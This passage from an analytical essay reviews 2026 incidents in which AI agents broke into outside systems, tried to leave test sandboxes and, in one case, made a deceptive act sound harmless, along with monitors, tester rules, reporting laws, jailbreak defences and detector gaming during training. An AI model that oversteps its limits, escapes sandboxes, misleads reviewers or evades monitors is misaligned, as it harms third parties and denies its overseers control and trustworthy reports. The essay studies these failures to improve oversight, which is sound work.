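These experiments have weaknesses. A replay keeps the model's earlier misconduct in its memory, which may encourage more misconduct, and the researchers used other AI models to classify most of the answers. The researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant and found no single root cause, although Anthropic concluded that leaving certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training had been a mistake. Still, the new account is more convincing than the old one because it is based on what the models did when the evidence changed,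 as well as on their own explanations.

### A cause that several incidents share

Comparing incidents showed that agents often caused trouble when they couldn't complete their task as set, a pattern that could have been missed in any single incident. At OpenAI, the hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

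Anthropic's cases fit the same pattern. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. The research model couldn't reach its target at all. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others because of these attempts, although the model still broke into someone else's system.

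Both companies changed their practice as a result. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task has a solution before giving it to a model. OpenAI is training its models to recognise a broken task and either ask for clarification or stop safely. The earlier count of pairs would predict this sort of gain, since each additional incident gives investigators more comparisons to make.

### Tests built from the incidents

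Anthropic turned the incidents into tests that it now runs before releasing a model. One is a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, with no solution inside the permitted area. Another gives the model ordinary programming work that it can't finish without leaving its sandbox. A third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. The following table gives the share of runs in which each of three models misbehaved.

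| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 150 runs in the hacking exercise, the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, is too large to be due to chance, though the gap between 31% and 33% could easily be. The newer models did no better than Opus 4.7, which took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so the improvement since then doesn't show that each generation is safer than the last.

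The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this in real use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that took a severely harmful action wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks a target because it has recognised a simulation may be less dangerous than the percentages suggest, but Mythos 5 had also given the same justification for its actions on the real internet.

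The audit also didn't cause the improvement. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents, and it attributes the decline to other changes in training. By Flowerday and colleagues' standard, Anthropic will have learned from the incidents only if they prompt changes that make later models do better on these tests. The audit provided a way to check this with a kind of hacking exercise Anthropic had never tried before, one that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

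### New monitoring and rules for testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity evaluations and, briefly, its internal ones. It built a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. While checking recent evaluations, it found several near misses in which models had used badly configured sandboxes without harming any outside system.

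On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before each evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to find a way out under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable.
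- The prompt names the targets and actions that are allowed, and gives limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

The rule about wording follows from the incidents. A claim about the environment can turn out to be false, and a model that notices this may conclude that nothing else it sees is real, whereas an instruction still applies if the tester has made a mistake. The rules work only if testers agree to follow them, but Anthropic has a strong bargaining position because it controls access to its models.

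Anthropic also tested its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The new blocking monitor reliably caught the behaviour it was built to catch, so the results from two monitors built for other purposes are more informative. The one that screens actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The other, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic is trying to correct this weakness, which it might not have found without a real case.

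OpenAI's monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the hacking test. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to improve the system's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. It has since extended monitoring to all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, and it is adding decoy-based tripwires.

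The more important change may be a new rule that the people who receive the alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. On 27 June, staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alarm was false. False alarms will now interrupt more legitimate work, but having half an hour to investigate before pausing should keep the disruption reasonable.

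### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August, joined by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another. They revised their report substantially after each return visit.

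To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some transcripts broke off early or had gaps, and about 7% contained small alterations that agents had made as experiments. The investigators found no sign of larger tampering but couldn't rule it out.

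There was also too much material for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case made a plainly deceptive act sound harmless. METR couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it, but still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them.

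OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, so METR didn't examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether the result might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

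METR had argued for broader access in a proposal on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. It had already recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

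Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, came closer to this. It gave METR eight weeks, which the two could extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees could also share confidential information with the investigators.

Unlike visitors who arrive after an accident, evaluators who worked inside a company permanently could notice a warning like the one of 27 June in time to act on it. They would still need the company's permission to look and, probably, to publish. A redaction may protect a trade secret, but readers can't easily tell when it also protects the company's reputation.

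### When the law requires a report

None of these investigations began with a legal order. By early December 2026, however, two laws required some AI incidents to be reported, and a third was due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while a voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. It is less clear how the duty applies to a research model that never goes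 on sale, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 caused no known injuries, so most would qualify only under the deception clause, if at all.

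New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred.

All these deadlines depend on the company knowing about the incident, so none would have begun for Anthropic's January break-in until August. The laws also don't require other companies to search their own records after a report, and California's reports are confidential, with only an anonymous summary each year. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to act within two days. A confidential report to a regulator would not have done so unless the regulator had passed on a warning.

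Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have technical means to throttle their systems. This would help contain an incident, but only after somebody had noticed it.

### Whether more incidents make audits better

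A simple model shows how audits could gain from stress. Suppose that *N* similar incidents have occurred across the industry and that somebody notices each one with probability *p*. If anyone notices one, every company searches its records and finds a fraction *q* of the rest. The expected number found is

N × [p + q(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))]

The first term inside the brackets counts incidents that somebody notices directly. The second counts those that only the audits find, which can happen only if somebody has noticed at least one other incident. Let *p* be 10%, and let *q* be 75%, since Anthropic's first review found three of its four incidents.

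| Incidents | Found without audits | Found with audits | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |

Doubling the number of incidents from five to ten triples the number found. The averaging test gives H = (0 + 5.1)/2 − 1.7, or about +0.9, so over this range the audits gain from variation in the number of incidents as well as from an increase. A decoy doesn't gain from variation, because each alarm reveals only the intruder that set it off. The last column also rises, so more incidents leave more of them undiscovered even though the audits find a larger share. With five incidents, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that nobody notices any, in which case no audit begins.

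The events of 2026 depended on similar luck. Hugging Face had a security team that caught the intruders. OpenAI's decisive alert was about activity that played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection. The truth would probably have come out eventually, because Hugging Face's investigators had found traces that led to OpenAI. OpenAI then published what it knew, and Anthropic chose to check whether it had the same problem. If any of these companies had acted differently, Anthropic's four incidents might still be unknown.

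One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If so, companies should not wait for another accident before they search their records. Anthropic took a day or two to find three incidents in records it already had, and it could have done so in May. OpenAI's disclosure contained no information about those runs, but it gave Anthropic a reason to examine them. With a thorough search every month, the average delay before somebody looked for an incident would be about two weeks, compared with three to seven months for Anthropic's incidents.

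## Red-team and failure testing that feeds back into the defence

An audit has to wait for something to go wrong. A red team can cause the failure itself, at a time and place where it does little harm. An attack that succeeds in a test improves nothing, however, until the defenders have taken it through the rest of a loop:

1. Testers attack the safeguard.
2. They record each attempt in full, along with the version of the safeguard they attacked.
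3. Engineers generalise from the example, by working out why the attack succeeded and producing others that would succeed for the same reason.
4. They retrain the safeguard on those examples or patch the flaw.
5. Testers repeat the original attack and try variants that the engineers kept out of the training data.
6. The engineers run the new version on ordinary, harmless requests to see whether it refuses more of them.

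The last check, a test on harmless requests, is easy to neglect. Without it, a useless filter that blocked every message would seem to work, because it would stop every attack.

### Breaking software on purpose

*Chaos Engineering* (2017), a paper from Netflix, describes how the company routinely caused failures in its own systems. A tool called Chaos Monkey shut down live virtual machines at random, so engineers had to design services that could keep working if any one machine failed. Chaos Kong exercises simulated the loss of a whole region of Amazon's data centres. In other tests, engineers made requests between services fail and checked that the system got worse gradually instead of collapsing.

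By 2019 Netflix had automated much of this work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a platform that slows down one service, or makes it return errors, and checks whether the whole system stays healthy. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists the principles behind such experiments. Engineers predict a failure's effects before causing it, base the failure on real events, test the live system continuously and keep the side effects small. Continuous testing matters because Netflix changes its code and settings hundreds of times a day, and any change could undo an earlier repair.

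Machine failures are easier to learn from than attacks, because an attacker who finds one route closed will try another. By contrast, once a service can survive the loss of a region, it will probably survive the next such loss too.

### Collecting the examples that fool a model

Researchers built Adversarial NLI, the test of language understanding that Jin and Lee cite as partly antifragile, in a loop with human adversaries. A writer read a short passage and wrote a statement about it, trying to make the model misjudge whether the passage supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Other people then checked that the writer was right and the model wrong.

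The researchers collected more than 160,000 examples in three rounds. The first round targeted BERT, then a leading language model. For the second, they switched to RoBERTa and added the first round's examples to its training data. The third round added more varied passages, including news and fiction. Writers needed about three tries to fool the first model and about six to fool each of the later ones. Feeding examples back into training doesn't account for all of the increase, because RoBERTa was already a stronger model than BERT.

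Dynabench turned the method into a permanent platform in 2021, covering question answering, sentiment and hate speech as well as the original task. Because a fixed test stops being informative once models have mastered it, Dynabench let people keep writing new examples against the latest model. In both projects, a mistake had no consequence beyond the time the writer spent.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

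Adaptive attackers have broken many published defences against jailbreaks, some within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed and learning to block each new kind quickly.

They tested the idea on six known attack strategies. For each, they showed a defence one or more successful examples and then measured how often new attacks succeeded. Some of the new attacks used the same strategy, and others used a variant the defence had not seen. The defences protected three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open ones.

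To generalise from so few examples, the researchers had a language model imitate them, a step they call "jailbreak proliferation". The model made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write a similar attack with a different harmful aim. The researchers then compared five ways of using the imitations, mixed with harmless requests, to improve the defence. The best was to retrain the filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

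Peng and colleagues report that, after one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold (99.6%) for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold (93.6%) for the variants. Out of 1,000 attacks of each type that would previously have succeeded, about 4 of the same kind and 64 of the variants would still get through.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time against a filter retrained without them and 1.3% of the time against one retrained with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest, but it didn't fall steadily as the models became more capable.

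After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more harmless requests in the test. The researchers had set its threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before. This result may make the method look better than it is, because the harmless requests used for training came from the same collection as those used for testing. A company's real traffic might differ more from its training data.

The benchmark also assumes that somebody can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. The researchers used an automatic judge and treated its verdicts as correct. A company has no such judge, and its analysts may never notice the most successful attacks. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, so the 93.6% doesn't show how the filter would perform against people studying its latest version, or against a strategy unrelated to the original six.

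Rapid response is best suited to harms that build up slowly. Peng and colleagues concede that it may not be enough on its own if a single answer could do serious damage.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic tries to build defences that generalise to attacks it has not yet seen. Its constitutional classifiers are filters whose training data comes from a written list of what a model may and may not discuss. A language model turns the list into thousands of example conversations, and software then translates them, rephrases them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the company can add a rule and generate new training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the filters generally improved with more data and more kinds of transformation.

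The main concern was universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. A person trying to make a chemical weapon would need many correct answers, so a trick that yields only one is much less useful. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 actively took part, and the researchers estimate that these participants together spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

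The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained such answers to more than six. Many of the highest-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading more than in the filters. One report did seem to show a universal jailbreak, but that jailbreak exploited a mistake in the software connecting the filter to the model. Testers need to attack the whole system, because a defence can fail even when its classifier works.

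The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more computation. In an automated test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers.

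Human attackers did better than expected from the automated test. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration. In ordinary use, the company could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers if it found a weakness. The participants also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

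### The 2026 classifiers

Further testing showed that some attacks got past the filters because one classifier checked the user's messages and a separate one checked the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was stronger but took 50% more computation to run, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model already produces while writing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

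The table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
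| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the computing needed for the safeguard has fallen sharply, to about 1% of what running the model takes, and that the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the 2025 version's. The 87% figure relies on the original measurement of the 2025 version, which was 0.38%. In the newer measurements, that version refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse 5,000 of them.

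The evidence for greater security is weaker because serious flaws are rare. At the old design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would find no more than one about 12% of the time. Testers found 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design. If all four systems were equally strong, a gap that large in favour of the newer ones would arise about one time in twenty. The researchers also changed some of the questions, the payments and the models being protected during testing, so the attempts aren't strictly comparable.

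Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions. Participants in the previous version's bounty programme hadn't found a universal jailbreak either, but more expert testers outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore mainly shows what its participants could do in the time they were willing to spend.

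### What bug bounties buy

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the private test of its prototype and $55,000 for the public demonstration, or about $20 and $15 per estimated hour of work. Few professionals would work at that rate, but a bounty attracts people who hope for the large prize or enjoy the problem. An attacker with more at stake might be much more persistent.

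Prizes for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its later programmes paid up to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got them answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000.

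OpenAI's announcements don't include results, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps a working attack away from criminals while the company repairs the flaw, but it also prevents other developers from testing their own models for the same flaw, so only OpenAI's defence improves. Outsiders also can't tell why the prize rose, because they don't know whether anyone had won it.

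### A repair and its cost to users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Amazon researchers found a way past them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. After learning of this, the US government restricted the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and users regained access on 1 July.

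The repair also made Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Three weeks earlier, a spokesperson discussing another of the model's safeguards had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, they usually send it to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on every task in one independent benchmark, so the testers couldn't properly evaluate the model they thought they were using. Anthropic also blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It later rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology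 requests were then sent to the weaker model.

A safety filter may interrupt less often because it has become more accurate or because its rules have been relaxed. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the hacking safeguards on the next version interrupted about 60% less often per programming session, partly because Anthropic had decided to let the model search for vulnerabilities. To find out how much of the drop came from better accuracy, the company would have to run both filters on the same requests and judge them by the same rules.

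Some reported jailbreaks are not serious enough to justify an urgent repair that inconveniences thousands of users. Anthropic has published, for comment, a draft scale that rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. It helps to have such a scale ready before the next report arrives.

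### The arithmetic of learning from attacks

Suppose attackers make 50 attempts on a safeguard that never changes, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the defenders see every attempt and each one helps them cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the chances run 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. After *n* attempts the expected total is

0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

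which comes to about 0.1 for 50 attempts, a fifth of the total for the fixed safeguard.

| Attempts | Expected successes, fixed safeguard | Expected successes, learning safeguard | Chance that the next attempt beats the learning safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.35% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.00003% |

Each attack makes the next one less likely to succeed, but the expected total still rises with every attempt.

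Successful red-team attacks do no harm, unlike real ones. If testers make the first 20 attempts, real attackers start with a 0.12% chance of success instead of 1%, and their first 50 attempts yield about 0.012 expected successes. This reduces the expected harm to about an eighth of what it would be if the safeguard learned only from real attacks.

The safeguard can also pass Taleb's averaging test. Suppose it loses its improvements at the end of each year. If it faces either no attempts or 100 in a year, with equal probability, the expected number of successful attempts is 0.05 a year, compared with 0.1 if it always faces 50. As with the analyst who compares incidents across days, this advantage disappears if the improvements last, so a good repair process would remove the curvature that makes the safeguard antifragile by Taleb's definition.

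### Unseen attacks and narrow fixes

Defenders rarely see every attempt. If they notice one in five at random, the average cut per attempt falls from 10% to 2%, and the expected number of successes in 50 attempts rises from 0.1 to 0.32. The safeguard still improves, but prevents only about a third of the harm.

Fixes may also not work against some kinds of attack. Suppose a fifth of the original 1% chance comes from methods that no update affects. Even if the defenders see everything, the expected total for 50 attempts is 50 × 0.002 + 0.8 × 0.0995, or about 0.18. For 500 attempts it is 1.08, and those methods account for 93% of it. More data about the familiar attacks would hardly lower that total. With both problems together, 50 attempts yield 0.35 expected successes, which is closer to the fixed safeguard than to the ideal one.

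The results from Peng and colleagues suggest a different pattern, because their defences learn from attacks that have already succeeded. If nothing improves until the first success, 50 attempts with a 1% chance each still have a 39.5% chance of at least one success. Cutting the success rate 240-fold after that lowers the expected number of successes only from 0.5 to 0.4.

Over 5,000 attempts the benefit is much larger. A fixed safeguard would fail about 50 times. With rapid response, the first success comes after about 100 attempts on average, and the remaining 4,900 attempts add about 0.2 more successes. If the attackers switched to variants and nobody updated the filter again, a 15-fold cut in the success rate would leave about 3.3 further successes. Rapid response can therefore prevent most of the successful attacks in a long campaign, but it does little to prevent the first.

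### Wider defences and longer lists

If testers only repeat the old attacks after an update, they can't tell whether the defence now stops new attacks or only those already known. In the rapid-response experiments, one defence, much like the phrase filter, used text patterns written by a language model. Given one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but the retrained filter kept much more of its advantage when the attacks changed.

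Anthropic's switch to a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation broadened the defence by removing a weakness that many kinds of attack exploited. The Fable 5 patch works against the one reported technique, blocking it in over 99% of cases, but its broader effect is harder to judge because Anthropic published no comparable figure for variants.

A fair test would compare the old and new filters at the same refusal rate on harmless requests, using three sets of attacks: those that prompted the update, variants of them, and unrelated attacks the engineers had never seen. Improvement on all three sets would show that the defence had become stronger in general, rather than only patched against the first. The tests Anthropic built from its 2026 incidents could be used in the same way for agents. Old attacks should stay in the collection, since retraining can reopen a gap that an earlier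 update closed.

Even a large collection of tests becomes less useful as engineers tune the filter to it. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying only on automated tests and recommend regular attacks by human testers. Changing the testers also helps, because people who have attacked the same filter for a year are likely to repeat ideas that worked before.

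## How the signals are gamed, ignored or suppressed

A test suite can become outdated even when everyone wants it to keep working. Other signals fail because someone has a reason to undermine them. An attacker may want to hide an alarm, and a manager with a deadline may want to explain it away.

### Alarms set off on purpose

An attacker who can't avoid alarms can set off so many that nobody finds the one that matters. Suppose a team can read 100 alerts a day and usually receives 100, of which five concern real attacks. If an attacker adds 900 fake alerts a day and the team can't tell them apart, it will read only a tenth of what it receives. On average, it will then see one real alert every two days instead of five a day.

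Security teams are often overloaded even when nobody is trying to overload them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a nine-person security team at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's network monitor raised about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct but had a harmless explanation, such as old software the centre had chosen to keep. Even on the quietest days, all nine people reading alerts for eight hours would have had about 11 seconds for each one. From 2020 the centre therefore let a router handle some alerts automatically.

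One attacker can unintentionally set off many alerts. A single break-in in November 2021 produced about 1,100, nearly all from one burst of login attempts. Although the team had too many alerts, the network monitor gave no useful one for four of the eleven successful attacks in the period.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* measured what false alarms do to reviewers.

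In a 2023 experiment, 51 volunteers, many of them computing students, played junior analysts and decided which simulated login alarms to pass on to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The median participant in each group passed on about 85% of the real alarms. Of the alarms the median participant passed on, 80% were real in the first group and 33% in the second. The second group also took 40% longer.

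Most of that drop in accuracy comes from the base-rate effect again rather than from worse judgement. The first group passed on roughly a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same, only about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The lost time matters more. At the two groups' average speeds, an hour's work would cover about 115 real alarms in the first group and about 24 in the second. Nobody in the experiment worked for more than an hour, so the results don't show what happens late in a long shift. An earlier study of phishing emails, by Sawyer and Hancock, found that people missed more attacks when 99% of the messages were harmless.

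*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes overloaded analysts who cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or reading only those that a tool has labelled severe. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. The survey also found persistent gaps in research on how well alert screening withstands adversaries. The evidence that overload harms review is therefore much better than the evidence on how often attackers cause it deliberately.

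### What volume alone does in hospitals

Hospital staff face a similar flood of alarms, though no adversary causes it. The equipment around an adult intensive-care patient raises about 820 alarms a day, and over 80% need no action, according to figures cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites another count, in which 71% of alarms were valid and 15% were false. Both can be right, because a monitor may correctly detect a dip in oxygen that needs no action because it corrects itself within seconds. A more accurate sensor would not remove that alarm, just as a more accurate detector would not have removed the harmless half of the alerts in Illinois.

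Doctors dismiss most drug-interaction warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system and brought back a more selective version with 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily. Doctors who rightly override irrelevant warnings can, out of habit, also override the few that are relevant.

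*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on portable monitors, reports that staff deliberately switched alarms off in some cases. Of the 48 studies of alerts in the review, 30 found mainly negative effects.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Reviewers may have too much work to assess each alert properly, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Extra staff would help with overload, but they too would grow used to repeated alerts. The research doesn't settle which cause matters more. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported overriding more of them than those who received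 fewer than 10, but the study relied on the nurses' own accounts at a single point in time.

### Limiting the damage from a flood

A defender can group repeated alerts, so that a thousand similar login attempts appear as one entry with a count. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules that don't limit repeated alerts in this way cause significantly more work for analysts. A security team that applied this and other design principles reduced its workload while maintaining coverage. Grouping works less well when an intruder triggers many different kinds of alerts, so a team should also reserve some time for alerts that are hard to fake in bulk without giving the intruder away, such as those from decoys.

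An outsider can also trigger an automatic defence on purpose so that it blocks legitimate work. This does more damage when the response is faster and broader. Suppose a company loses 1,000 hours of work to a missed attack and 10 hours to an unnecessary pause. It should pause whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds about 1%. An attacker who adds 200 fake alarms for every real one reduces that chance to 0.5%, and ignoring the alarms then looks sensible.

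It is better to make the pause less disruptive. If the defence suspends only the account or test run that triggered the alarm, and this loses one hour, a pause is worthwhile even when the chance that the alarm is real is only about 0.1%. OpenAI's rule of pausing an activity after 30 minutes of doubt suits a hacking test, which can wait, but a pause in a hospital's records system could itself endanger patients.

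### Detectors that affect a model's reward

A model under training can learn to satisfy or avoid a detector that affects its reward while continuing the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. Training rewards the absence of a flag, whether the model behaved well or the detector missed something.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 practice tasks. A detector used in training catches 90 of these cases. A second detector, which has no influence on training, catches 80% of cheating, whatever form it takes. The table below shows two ways training might turn out.

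| | Cheating the training detector catches | Cheating it misses | Total cheating | Flags from the separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80 |
| After training, if the model mostly stops cheating | 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| After training, if the cheating changes form | 5 | 75 | 80 | 64 |

The training detector flags five tasks in both outcomes, so a developer who relied on it would see the same 94% improvement in each and would need the separate detector to tell them apart.

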